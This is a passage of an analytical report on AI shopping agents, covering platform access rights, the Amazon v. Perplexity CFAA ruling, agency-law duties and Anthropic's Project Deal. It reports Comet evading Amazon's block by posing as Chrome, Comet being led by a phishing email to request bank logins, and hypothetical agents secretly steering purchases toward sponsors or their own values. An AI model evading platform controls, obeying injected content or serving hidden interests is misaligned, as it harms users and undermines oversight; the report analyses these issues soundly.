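This reply shows that "entitled" is ambiguous. If users are entitled only to what the contract allows, any platform can defeat the delegation principle by adding a sentence to its terms. The principle must therefore be a claim about which terms a platform should be able to impose, which the contract cannot settle. The comparisons with assistants and browsers make that claim more plausible but don't prove it. Kerr takes the middle position that a term against password sharing does not make an assistant's access a trespass, but that the owner may suspend the account of a customer who breaks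 it.

Rinehart objects that a right to use agents would make the government override private contracts and force companies to re-engineer their systems before standards have settled. The engineering objection seems overstated for an agent that uses a marketplace's ordinary pages, because the marketplace would mainly have to stop blocking it, though checking its authorisation would take some work. Rinehart is right about contracts, but legislators override consumer contracts fairly often. *Consumer Agents* (Van Loo, 2026) cites a 2018 California law that requires businesses to give consumers their data in a machine-readable form, which consumers can share with other companies.

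Van Loo also documents what companies did when they could decide for themselves whether to allow access. AutoSlash rebooked customers' rental cars when prices fell, but had to stop after leading rental companies denied it access. American Airlines sued AwardWallet, which showed travellers all their frequent-flier balances in one app, even though the customers had approved the access. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to the developer of Unfollow Everything, a tool that cleared a user's feed with one click. Companies usually cite privacy or security in such disputes. Van Loo suspects these reasons are a pretext, because the same companies give many other outsiders access while blocking tools that help customers find better deals. These are selected cases, and nobody has counted how many tools companies have stopped this way, but they show that a user's permission has often done very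 little by itself to secure access.

*Delegation Rights* uses an economic model to explain why this might matter even to people who never receive such a letter. If a platform can cut off agents at will, users and providers will invest too little in them, because the platform can use that threat once the money is spent. PriceZombie, a price-comparison app, reportedly lost 90% of its revenue within days when Amazon withdrew its API access. The model also counts against an unconditional right, since a provider does not bear all the costs its agent imposes on others. *Delegation Rights* therefore favours protecting only agents that meet verifiable standards. Its simulations illustrate this reasoning but do not estimate the size of the effects.

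### The platform's property

Companies such as Amazon and X argue that they own their infrastructure and may decide who uses it. US competition law largely supports them. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a customer of one of Verizon's competitors argued that Verizon had broken antitrust law by not properly sharing its network with rivals, as the Telecommunications Act of 1996 required. The Supreme Court disagreed and affirmed that companies have no general duty to aid their rivals. A narrow exception survives from *Aspen Skiing* (1985), but Pattison and colleagues expect platforms to argue that blocking an agent falls outside it.

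They reply that they want to change the law, not to win under it. That is a fair answer to *Trinko*, because Congress had already required Verizon to share by statute, and the Court declined only to add an antitrust duty. *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights* (Boulos, 2025), which predates the joint paper, explains why other existing laws do not help much either. Antitrust law corrects abuses of monopoly, but companies across the industry block agents. Anti-discrimination law protects particular groups, but platforms block everyone's agents. Boulos therefore wants a specific right of access that applies whatever tool a person uses.

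A platform could still say that such a law would be unjust because it owns the servers. Pattison and colleagues respond that the law has long protected screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people, and ad blockers. Both stand between the user and the page, often against the site owner's commercial wishes, so owning a site has never meant full control over how people use it. They add that platforms present themselves as neutral forums when they want to avoid liability for what users do, and should accept some limits in return.

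The case for screen readers rests on disability, so it extends most naturally to people who need an agent for the same reason. Ad blockers are more like the pump, since people use them for convenience. But an ad blocker changes what appears on the user's own screen, whereas an agent places orders on the marketplace's servers. A site may also refuse to serve visitors who block its ads, and many news sites do. The ad blocker example therefore supports only the claim that users do no wrong by trying to use such tools, while the delegation principle also needs platforms to have a duty to let those users in.

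The property objection is also stronger against rivals than against customers. The shopper wants to buy something the marketplace sells, and the agent requests nothing more. The agent's provider may be a rival, though, since it could send its users to other shops. Amazon is both a marketplace and an agent provider. Wu notes that its Buy for Me feature completes purchases on other retailers' websites for Amazon's customers.

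### Agents with their own accounts

In March 2026 TomWikiAssist, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude, began editing Wikipedia and writing new articles. Volunteers soon flagged the agent, which identified itself as an AI, and Wikipedia banned it. Its operator could presumably have edited by hand, so the ban could be seen as blocking the operator's delegate.

That seems wrong, because the agent had joined as an extra participant, and one person's permission to edit Wikipedia does not include permission to add editors. Pattison and colleagues also accept the ban, but under their restriction principle, which lets a platform act against demonstrated harm and, in exceptional cases, reserve a space for humans. The choice of principle matters because, if the delegation principle covered the agent, Wikipedia would have to show a concrete risk before banning it. Otherwise, the operator has to persuade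 the editors to admit it. Requiring operators to persuade editors first is the better rule for agents with their own accounts, since hundreds of them could arrive before the volunteers had documented any harm.

An agent inside its user's messaging account is harder to classify, because the user has delegated access to it but the friends whose messages it reads have authorised nothing. For this reason, *Delegation Rights* gives privacy and identity more weight in closed social networks than in shops. A user's right to read a friend's message does not by itself give the user a right to show it to another company's software.

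None of this requires agents to have rights of their own. In *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026) warn against confusing operational autonomy with "moral or legal agency", and want every action to be traceable to whoever authorised it. A permission that comes from a person is also easier to limit. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* explains that a delegate normally holds only part of the principal's authority. The permission ends when the person withdraws it or, under the American Law Institute's rules, when the delegate has notice that the person has died. A right belonging to the agent could outlast both events, and a provider could create more holders of the right by copying the software. Pattison and colleagues defend access partly on the ground that the agent gains nothing from it, which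 would also make the agent an odd holder of a right.

### The shopper's pump

The pump purchase is close to the best case for the delegation principle. The shopper may buy from the marketplace, people routinely leave such purchases to others, and the agent works in the shopper's own session. Under the principle, the marketplace could not refuse the agent merely for being software. The protection covers only the purchase of one compatible pump for $60 or less. If the agent orders a $75 pump, or sends the sellers' notes to its provider as training data, it exceeds the shopper's authority and loses that protection. The marketplace may not notice the overspending, because it receives a valid order from a signed-in customer and never sees the shopper's instruction.

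The principle is still a proposal, and a marketplace with terms like eBay's could close the shopper's account for using any agent. Amazon's terms also let it close accounts over agents that break its rules, but Wu found no sign in the court record that it had closed the account of anyone who used Perplexity's agent.

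## Who is acting when an agent uses a website: US court rulings

If a marketplace sues over a shopping agent, a court may have to decide whether the shopper, the company that runs the agent, or both visited the site. The answer can determine whether anyone broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to rule on this question, according to the law firm WSGR's alert *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The court decided on narrow grounds that the user was the visitor.

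### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) began in 1984 as a law against breaking into computers. Lawmakers were worried about break-ins like the one in the film *WarGames*, where a teenager gets into a military supercomputer and nearly starts a nuclear war. A House committee thought the film realistic, according to the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group EFF and four other organisations filed in support of Perplexity. The original law covered government computers and those with national security or financial data. It now covers any computer used in interstate commerce, which includes practically every commercial web server.

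The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, but a company that suffers a loss can also sue. The judge who wrote the Ninth Circuit's opinion, Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, lists what the company must prove:

1. The defendant intentionally accessed a computer.
2. The defendant had no authorisation, or exceeded it.
3. The defendant obtained information by doing so.
4. The information came from a protected computer.
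5. The loss came to at least $5,000 within a year.

Courts interpret these elements the same way in civil and criminal cases, so a broad reading that helps Amazon win damages also makes more conduct criminal. For that reason judges apply the rule of lenity, which resolves real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. California's similar law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, also covers anyone who knowingly and without permission causes a computer "to be accessed".

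### Earlier cases on trespass, scraping and borrowed logins

Website owners have also relied on trespass to chattels, an old tort that protects movable property from interference. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), eBay sued a company whose crawler copied its auction listings so that people could search several auction sites at once. The crawler made about 100,000 requests a day, a small share of eBay's traffic. A federal judge in California still ordered the company to stop crawling the site, partly because eBay's service could suffer if other companies did the same.

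The California Supreme Court narrowed this tort in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). A former Intel employee had sent emails criticising the company to thousands of its staff, and continued after Intel told him to stop. The court held that this was not trespass, because the emails neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired how they worked. The time staff spent reading the emails or trying to block them did not count as harm to the computers.

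The CFAA does not require that kind of harm, so it became more attractive to platforms. Power Ventures ran a site that showed people their contacts from several social networks on one page. For a promotion, it used Facebook to message its users' friends, with the users' consent. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that this consent might at first have led the company to believe it had permission, but that it was not enough once Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter, so the company broke the law by continuing.

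The Supreme Court took a narrower view of the CFAA in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had used his valid login to look up a licence plate in exchange for money. The Court held that he had not exceeded authorised access, because he was allowed into the database, though not for that purpose. It compared authorisation to a gate that is either up or down, and described access as entering a computer system or part of one.

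In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit applied the gate test to hiQ, which had scraped public LinkedIn profiles after LinkedIn told it to stop. Anyone could view the profiles without logging in, so there was no gate, and the judges thought the CFAA probably did not apply. But later that year, a district judge found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement.

By 2025, a company in the western states could scrape public pages with little risk under the CFAA, but it faced a much greater risk if it entered a customer's password-protected account after the platform had refused it access. An agent buying a pump uses both kinds of access, because it reads public listings and then orders from inside the shopper's account.

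### How Amazon and Perplexity came to court

Amazon's objections to Perplexity's shopping tools go back to November 2024. *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer, describes a feature called Buy with Pro, which Perplexity used to order goods for customers through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself. This could make returns difficult. Amazon says Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of the store until the companies reached terms.

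In 2025 Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional AI agent called the Assistant. Comet works inside the customer's own Amazon account, so the Assistant, unlike Buy with Pro, is a delegated agent. Amazon noticed the Assistant in August and asked Perplexity to identify it. When Perplexity refused, Amazon blocked the agent. According to Kaba's letter, a new version of Comet got around the block within 24 hours. Amazon complained again in September.

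According to Smith, the dispute centres on Perplexity's decision not to use the browser's user-agent string to reveal when a user had switched on an AI agent. The string allegedly identified Comet as Google Chrome. If it had disclosed the agent, Amazon could have recognised and blocked the Assistant, so Perplexity had an obvious reason not to disclose it. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string after the August block.

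Amazon's letter of October 31 gave Perplexity until Monday, November 3, to comply. Amazon sued the next day under the CFAA and the California law, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. In its complaint, Amazon argues that a trespass with "code rather than a lockpick" is still unlawful (Insurance Journal, 2025). Perplexity had already accused Amazon of "bullying" to block innovation.

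Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues, on March 9, 2026. At the hearing, she indicated that the decision was close. In her order, she found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". She also counted the hours Amazon's employees had spent on tools to detect and block Comet towards the $5,000 loss. The injunction never took effect because the Ninth Circuit paused it a week later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

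### Which computer contacted which

The appeal turned on the path that data took. If a shopper had used Comet to buy the pump on Amazon, the process would have gone roughly like this:

1. The Comet browser, on the shopper's computer, requests a page from Amazon's server. If the shopper is logged in, it also sends a cookie, a string of characters by which Amazon recognises the account.
2. Amazon's server sends the page to the shopper's computer.
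3. The Assistant, which runs inside the browser, takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
4. Perplexity's servers work out the next step and send instructions back to the Assistant.
5. The Assistant carries them out in the browser, for example by adding the pump to the basket, and the browser sends Amazon another request.

Perplexity's servers choose the steps but never contact Amazon's servers directly. EFF adds that the shopper's password stays on the shopper's computer. But Kaba complains in a letter that Perplexity's terms give the company broad rights to collect passwords and payment details. Both can be true, since a company may reserve rights that its software does not use.

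### The arguments on each side

Perplexity compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card details at checkout without anyone thinking that Apple has visited Amazon. It argued that the Assistant has no intent of its own, so any intent belongs to the user. It also cited *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), in which a browser extension collected data that Facebook had already delivered to users' computers and sent it to a company. The district court held that collecting this data did not count as accessing Facebook's servers.

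Amazon replied that Safari and the BrandTotal extension were passive, whereas the Assistant moves through the store by itself. Perplexity had said that its agent "behaves like an efficient human shopper", and Amazon argued that this autonomy should count as Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers direct the agent. Neither Safari nor Power Ventures is a close comparison, because Safari does not choose products and Power Ventures used people's accounts to advertise its own site.

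Amazon also had practical reasons for wanting control. Kaba's letter cites reports that Comet was vulnerable to attacks through malicious links, and that in a security test it followed a phishing email to a fake site and asked its user for bank login details. Amazon also said Comet might miss the best price or delivery option and did not offer to add items to a delivery already on its way. The security concern is more serious because customers can judge whether an agent shops badly but may not notice that it has leaked their data.

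EFF argued that most of Amazon's pages are public, and that a public page does not become private because a visitor is logged in. This argument is convincing for the search for a pump but not for the order history or the checkout, which require a login. EFF also warned that Amazon's theory would let websites forbid password managers and screen readers. In 2020, Facebook invoked anti-hacking laws to threaten the makers of Friendly, an alternative browser, because it changed how Facebook looked to users.

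ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed with the Knight First Amendment Institute, comes closest to the delegation principle. It argues that a service acting with a user's consent, on information the user may see, "stands in the user's shoes". It focuses mainly on journalists and academics who use automated tools to look for discrimination or fraud. If a platform could create criminal liability by sending a cease-and-desist letter, it could shut down research that embarrassed it. The brief cites a survey of 167 researchers that found more than 100 studies of X had stalled, changed course or ended. Over half of those interviewed mentioned fear of a lawsuit from X. Because they could fear any kind of lawsuit, narrowing the CFAA would relieve only part of that fear.

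Trade groups for retailers, news publishers, airlines and software companies also filed briefs, which suggests that many industries expected the ruling to affect them. At the hearing in June, one judge worried about "unintended consequences" of upholding the injunction under a law much older than AI agents, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*.

### The ruling of August 4

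The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction because Amazon was unlikely to prove the first element, access. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which the judges took to mean a person or a company. On that reading, the Assistant is a tool, however advanced, so it cannot be the one who accesses Amazon.

The judges then had to decide whether the user or Perplexity was using the Assistant to enter Amazon's servers, since the statute's "whoever" can also be a company. They relied on *Van Buren*'s definition of access as entering a system, and on EFF's description of the data flow, which Smith quotes at length. They concluded that the user entered Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but these activities "by themselves" did not amount to entering the computers.

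*Power Ventures* seemed to point the other way. Smith answers that the earlier court assumed that Power Ventures had accessed Facebook and analysed only whether that access was authorised. This is a fair way to distinguish the case, but it does not explain why choosing every click should count for less than sending the request, when those choices do much to determine the result.

The rule of lenity supported the judges' conclusion. Even if Amazon's reading was reasonable, it was novel and far from the law's purpose of stopping hackers. It could also expose customers to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain unauthorised access, and the judges doubted that Congress intended this for people who use a browser to shop.

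The California claim failed for the same reason, but that reason is more questionable here because Perplexity's instructions arguably do cause Amazon's computers "to be accessed", even if the user's browser makes the request. Smith accepts that the state law may define access more broadly, but says it still focuses on the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and again identifies that person as the user. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision overall and notes that the court reasoned largely the same way under both laws, even though California's is broader.

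The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon relied on statements that the Assistant "may not" choose the best price or product. Only one of the security risks that its expert described involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon. Perplexity said that the expert had been unable to reproduce the risks fully and that it had since dealt with them. The judges' finding shows only that Amazon had not proved enough danger to justify an injunction, not that Comet was safe.

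Smith limits the decision to "access" under two statutes, on the evidence available before a trial. The judges did not rule on the other elements of the CFAA, including loss, or on whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the Assistant does. They also left open whether Perplexity might, on different facts, control the Assistant closely enough to count as entering Amazon's servers itself.

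### Would an agent in the cloud change the result?

Comet runs on the user's computer, but Meta's Muse and some other agents use a browser on the provider's computers. If the shopper sent such an agent to buy the pump, the provider's machine would request the page, hold the login cookie and place the order. The provider would then communicate directly with the marketplace's server, which Perplexity did not do.

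Some of the Ninth Circuit's reasoning would still apply to a cloud agent. It is as much a tool as the Assistant, and a broad reading of the CFAA would be just as dangerous for the agent's users. In a comment published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman mentions the *Cablevision* copyright case, in which a company recorded television programmes for its customers on its own equipment. The court held that the customers made the copies, because they pressed the button. By that logic, the shopper who orders a pump through a remote computer is still the one who visits the marketplace.

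Goldman also discusses a case that points the other way, Ticketmaster's 2007 win against RMG, which supplied ticket brokers with software for buying up scarce tickets. As Goldman understands the facts, the brokers ran the software, but RMG helped by relaying their requests through IP addresses associated with RMG, which made the requests harder to block. Goldman thinks courts will now have to examine exactly what a provider does for its users, and that a provider may become the legally relevant actor past some threshold that nobody has yet defined.

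A cloud provider would probably be in a weaker position than Perplexity. It could still argue that the user is acting, but it would lose the fact on which the Ninth Circuit relied most. If a court found that the provider had accessed the site, the case would depend on whether that access was authorised. On that question *Power Ventures* favours the platform, at least for pages behind a login and after a clear refusal. Providers therefore have a legal reason to run the browser on the customer's laptop, even though the model that makes the decisions can stay in the cloud and the shopper may notice no difference.

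### Amazon turns to contract law

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August ruling, calling Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on September 10, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports, so the ruling stands and the case continues in the district court.

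Amazon filed an amended complaint there on September 21. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that "its own servers contradicted". The August ruling depends on the facts as the judges understood them, so the accusation could reopen the question of access if the disputed statement concerns which computers contacted Amazon.

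The Ninth Circuit suggested that Amazon could rely on contract when Smith wrote in a footnote that the ruling does not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access through "private terms of service for its users". A contract claim against Perplexity is harder than one against a customer, because Amazon has to show that Perplexity accepted the terms itself or is responsible for its users' breaches. A trespass claim looks less promising, since *Hamidi* requires harm to the computers and Amazon has mostly complained about staff time and a worse shopping experience.

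If the user is the one who visits Amazon, the user also breaks Amazon's terms by sending an agent. Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue users, even under the CFAA. A CFAA suit over a mere breach of terms seems unlikely, because the Ninth Circuit has long refused to treat such breaches as federal crimes. A customer who kept accessing the site after Amazon closed their account would be in a much worse position, closer to that of Power Ventures.

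### How far the ruling supports delegation

The Ninth Circuit's description of the user as the one who accesses Amazon fits the delegation principle well. It also gives providers of agents that run on users' computers a good defence against accusations of hacking, at least in the western states. Courts elsewhere do not have to follow it.

But the judges never decided whether a user's permission is enough when the platform objects. Judge Chesney raised that question by finding that Comet had the user's permission but not Amazon's. The appeals court avoided it by deciding that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon at all. If a future court finds that a provider did access a platform, it will still have to decide which permission counts.

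The ruling also does not oblige a platform to admit anyone's agent. It addresses only when a provider breaks two anti-hacking laws, so Amazon can still detect and block a shopper's agent. The July paper by Pattison and colleagues predates the decision and describes the law as it stood while the injunction was on hold. The decision removes one threat to the agents they want to protect but does not create the right they propose.

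## What an agent owes the person it acts for

The delegation principle protects an agent because the agent acts for its user. If the shopper's agent looking for a pump also works for a sponsor, the shopper has less reason to want it and the marketplace has less reason to let it in. Agency law has long dealt with this problem in human representatives, mainly through duties of loyalty, care and obedience. For an AI agent, these duties would have to fall on its provider.

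### Loyalty, care and obedience

Loyalty means acting for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship. The American Law Institute also says an agent may not accept a material benefit from a third party for its work, deal with the principal on behalf of an opposing party, help the principal's competitors, or use the principal's property or confidential information for anyone else's purposes. A provider would breach this duty if it took money from a seller to steer the pump order, or if it told the seller the shopper was willing to pay $60.

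The duty of care concerns how well the agent does its work. The Maine Legislature's *§5-914. Agent's duties*, a statute on people who act under a power of attorney, requires "the care, competence and diligence ordinarily exercised by agents in similar circumstances". An agent that ordered a pump without reading the compatibility notes would fail this standard even if nobody had paid it to choose that pump. The standard would presumably rise as agents improve, because it depends on what other agents ordinarily do.

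The duty of obedience requires an agent to stay within the authority the principal has given and to follow lawful instructions. Riedl and Desai's *AI Agents and the Law* gives the example of a human agent who may spend up to $100 on sending a document overnight. An agent who spends $150 may have to pay the extra $50. But an agent who chooses a $95 courier over the $75 postal service because the post has been unreliable lately has probably acted reasonably. Paying more than the lowest price is therefore not disloyal in itself.

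These duties can conflict. Suppose the shopper names a particular $45 pump and tells the agent to buy it without asking further questions, but the seller notes that it fits only an older version of the dishwasher. To obey, the agent should place the order, but to act with care it should hold off. It could also buy the right pump for $55, which is within budget but not what the shopper asked for.

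In *Defining agency and its scope*, DeMott (2015), who led the drafting of the American Law Institute's rules, describes an agent as an extension of the principal, whereas a trustee is a substitute who decides what is best for somebody else. An agent has to interpret an instruction as it reasonably believes the principal would want when the agent acts. The shopper presumably wanted a working dishwasher and did not foresee this problem, so the agent should stop and ask, despite the instruction. If the shopper still wants the $45 pump, perhaps to repair a neighbour's older machine, the agent should buy it.

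It is unclear whether providers already owe these duties. DeMott discusses a lawsuit against Priceline, a travel site where customers could bid for hotel rooms. Priceline accepted a bid only if it could get the room for less, and it kept the difference without telling the customer. The customers argued that Priceline was their travel agent, because an agent may not do that, although a seller may. The provider of a shopping agent could similarly insist that it only sells software, which is one reason to write the duties into a statute.

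### Why the usual remedies fit software badly

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) combines agency law with the economics of principal-agent problems, which arise when people rely on others whose aims differ from theirs or whose work is hard to check. Its main example is a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months.

The user has too little information from the start. The user cannot easily know in advance whether the agent can do the task, or tell from a profit afterwards whether the agent made it honestly. A human agent must tell the principal about facts the principal would want to know. That duty is hard to apply to software because researchers cannot yet reliably establish what a model "knows" or whether it reports that knowledge accurately.

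The agent also has a lot of discretion, because the user has not said which website to use, what to sell or how to advertise it. Kolt suggests training agents to be uncertain about their principals' goals, so that they ask more often. But an agent that asked about every decision would save its user very little time.

On loyalty, Kolt finds limited but growing evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own. The more ordinary danger is that the company behind an agent uses customers' data for marketing or to train new models. Users may not know about these conflicts of interest, and they cannot write instructions that anticipate every one. Kolt therefore raises the idea of a rebuttable presumption of disloyalty, under which an agent would have to explain how its actions served the user.

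Agents can also pass work to other agents. A human agent may normally do this only with the principal's consent or in an emergency. If the pump agent hired a second agent to check compatibility, it is not obvious whether the second agent should report problems to the first agent or directly to the shopper.

People usually control human agents with incentives, monitoring and penalties. Kolt argues that none of these works well on software:

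- **Incentives.** A share of the profits motivates a person, but a program does not want money unless somebody builds it to. Doing so would create the conflict of interest that the incentive was supposed to remove. Many failures also come from incompetence, which better motivation would not fix.
- **Monitoring.** Even if an agent worked slowly enough to follow, a user who watched every step might as well do the task. Other AI agents could do the checking, but they can fail in the same ways.
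- **Penalties.** Fines, prison and a bad reputation do not deter a program. Its user can switch it off, but this may be expensive if a business depends on it.

The points about incentives and penalties are convincing for the program but much less so for its provider, which wants money and can be fined or lose customers. Kolt allows for this by proposing liability for the people and companies behind agents. Monitoring is the harder problem, because the provider may not be able to check everything its agents do either.

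Kolt also proposes greater visibility, through identifiers that show when an agent is involved, real-time tracking, activity logs, and better access to the underlying models for outside auditors. Kolt's proposal for inclusivity is harder to reconcile with loyalty. Kolt does not want agents to be single-mindedly loyal to their users, because an agent running an online shop might then discriminate unfairly on price or buy goods that do great environmental damage.

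Riedl and Desai imagine an agent that has to buy a phonograph for a user for under $500 and finds two identical ones. It picks the more expensive one because the seller has promised to help end animal cruelty, a cause that matches the values in the agent's training. Riedl and Desai regard this as a breach of loyalty, and think an agent should be loyal to its principal unless that would break the law.

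Kolt's concern is reasonable when it limits how an agent pursues its user's goals. A decent human assistant would also refuse to lie to a seller. But the agent should ask before spending the user's money on a cause the user has not chosen, however good the cause.

### Shadow principals

In *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, Stocker and Lehr (2025) call developers, platforms, advertisers and others "shadow principals" when an agent may serve their interests while appearing to work only for its user. Search engines and social media feeds already serve other parties' interests in this way. Agents make the problem worse because they are more deeply involved in their users' lives and can act on a biased choice without showing users the alternatives.

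In an example from Riedl and Desai, a user wants an item for less than $500, and the agent finds it for $425 and $450. The agent buys the $450 one because the agent's provider has a deal with that seller. The user gets the item within budget and may never learn about the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty.

The company that deploys an agent can produce this result without retraining the model by adding a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user normally does not see. Riedl and Desai point out that, as of February 2025, OpenAI's published specification for its models ranked the platform's instructions first, the developer's second and the user's third. This order has good uses, such as stopping a user from using an agent for fraud, but it would also let a hidden preference for certain sellers override the shopper's request for the lowest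 price.

Stocker and Lehr expect the temptation to grow. Advertisers pay for much of the web because people look at it. If agents browse on people's behalf, advertisers may start paying AI developers for influence over what the agents choose.

### Platform agents and agent advocates

Kapoor and colleagues contrast two kinds of agent. A platform agent comes from the platform it acts on, such as a marketplace's own shopping assistant. Kapoor and colleagues also use the term for agents from companies that hope to become platforms, including OpenAI. An agent advocate is controlled by its user and independent of the platforms it deals with. Most real agents would fall between the two.

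Kapoor and colleagues compare a lawyer, who represents one side, with a matchmaker, who goes between both. Platforms are go-betweens that also profit from each deal and decide what kinds of deals are possible. A platform's agent would do the same while learning far more about each user. They expect such agents to increase surveillance, favour the platform's products and advertisers, and block actions the platform dislikes before users can take them. Users would also find it harder to leave, because a rival's agent would not have years of knowledge about them. Kapoor and colleagues think most agents will develop this way by default, since platforms already have the customers, the data and large investments in AI to recover.

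An agent advocate could run on the user's own computer or in an encrypted private cloud. It could compare several marketplaces without letting them track the user, and make it easier to switch between them. For the dishwasher, the marketplace's assistant might already have the exact model on record from an earlier order. But the marketplace would have little reason to have its assistant mention that another site sells the same pump for $40.

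Kapoor and colleagues consider several objections, including that platform agents may never be reliable or cheap enough to do much harm, and that shops and news sites may block them. The doubt about reliability is weaker now, since agents already on sale can complete purchases. Some sites do block agents, but this hurts independent agents at least as much as platform agents, as Amazon's dispute with Perplexity shows.

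People may also prefer platform agents for their convenience. Kapoor and colleagues reply that even if only some of the predicted harms occur, they would justify moving as far towards advocates as is safe. This does not fully answer the objection, because some users will knowingly give up privacy for a better service. A stronger reply is that users' preference for platform agents means little until they can choose a good independent agent instead.

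The most serious objection is that agent advocates may not be feasible. Kapoor and colleagues concede that ensuring an agent's loyalty is "far from solved", that companies which start out serving users may later be tempted by the same profits as platforms, and that earlier attempts to decentralise the internet mostly failed. They are more hopeful now because an agent can work across several platforms, which gives users less reason to join the one everyone else uses. They also accept that advocates would not prevent fraud or collusion between agents, and say they are targeting only harms that come from platforms.

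They recommend three interventions:

1. Governments should give the public access to computing power and to capable AI models that no platform owns.
2. Open standards should let agents communicate, carry credentials that show who is responsible for them, and settle transactions through clearinghouses that watch for fraud and collusion.
3. Competition regulators should stop platforms from shutting agents out, and could require them to offer APIs to authorised agents.

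Regulatory intervention is closest to the delegation principle and would probably help independent agents most quickly. But none of the three interventions guarantees loyalty. A company could run an open model, hold a valid credential, have full access to every marketplace and still take a commission for choosing the $450 item. Independence from platforms removes one strong motive for disloyalty, but the duties are still needed because others remain.

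### When one side has the better agent

*New Perspectives on AI Agentiality and Democracy* (Reisman and Whitt, 2024) distinguishes how capable an agent is from how faithfully it serves its user. A perfectly loyal agent can still get its user a bad deal.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this in a small market for second-hand goods. In December 2025 the company's AI model, Claude, interviewed 69 employees in the San Francisco office about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to bargain. Each employee had a $100 budget and an agent with instructions based on the interview. The agents posted listings and haggled on Slack, and could not consult anyone once trading began.

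The researchers ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The participants did not know about this difference. They later exchanged real goods based on the deals from one of the all-Opus runs, where agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

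The table shows how much difference using Opus instead of Haiku made. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good.

| Measure | Difference with Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
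| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The price differences are fairly large for a market where the median item cost $12. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. The estimates may be somewhat too high, because Opus may also have been better at finding promising deals.

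Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent did not notice their disadvantage. Participants rated deals by both models as almost equally fair, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale with a midpoint of 4. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in another, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher. The fairness ratings are better evidence than these rankings, because a sample of 28 is too small to detect a modest preference reliably.

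Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices or the chance of a sale, so tough instructions did not make up for a weak model. Anthropic notes some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that how people prompt their agents affects performance. Anthropic is more confident in its results on model quality, which resemble those of a 2025 study by Zhu and colleagues.

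The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and professional sellers would have more reason to exploit a weak agent. Stocker and Lehr worry about an arms race that favours whoever can afford the best agent. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that users could tell their agents to deal only with agents of similar capability, though this would require trustworthy credentials. If the pump has a fixed price, bargaining skill does not matter, but the shopper still needs an agent good enough to identify the right pump. A provider that moves its customers to a cheaper AI model should tell them, since they may not be able to detect the change from the results.

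### Mistakes, self-dealing and the user's own judgement

One agent in Project Deal bought its user a snowboard identical to one the user already owned. It had inferred the user's taste almost perfectly but missed the obvious fact that the user did not need a second one. More information would probably have prevented this, since the interviews lasted less than ten minutes and the agents could not ask follow-up questions. Other gaps are harder to fill because, as Kolt observes, a person's interests can be inconsistent or change over time. DeMott's account of agency makes the task more manageable, because an agent has to work out only what its principal wants done, not what would be best for the principal's life.

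The snowboard mistake cost nobody any money, but suppose the pump agent buys a $58 pump when an equally good one costs $50. The agent may have misread a listing, or its provider may have a deal with the seller, and the purchase looks the same either way. The agent's explanation may not reveal which happened, because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached a decision.

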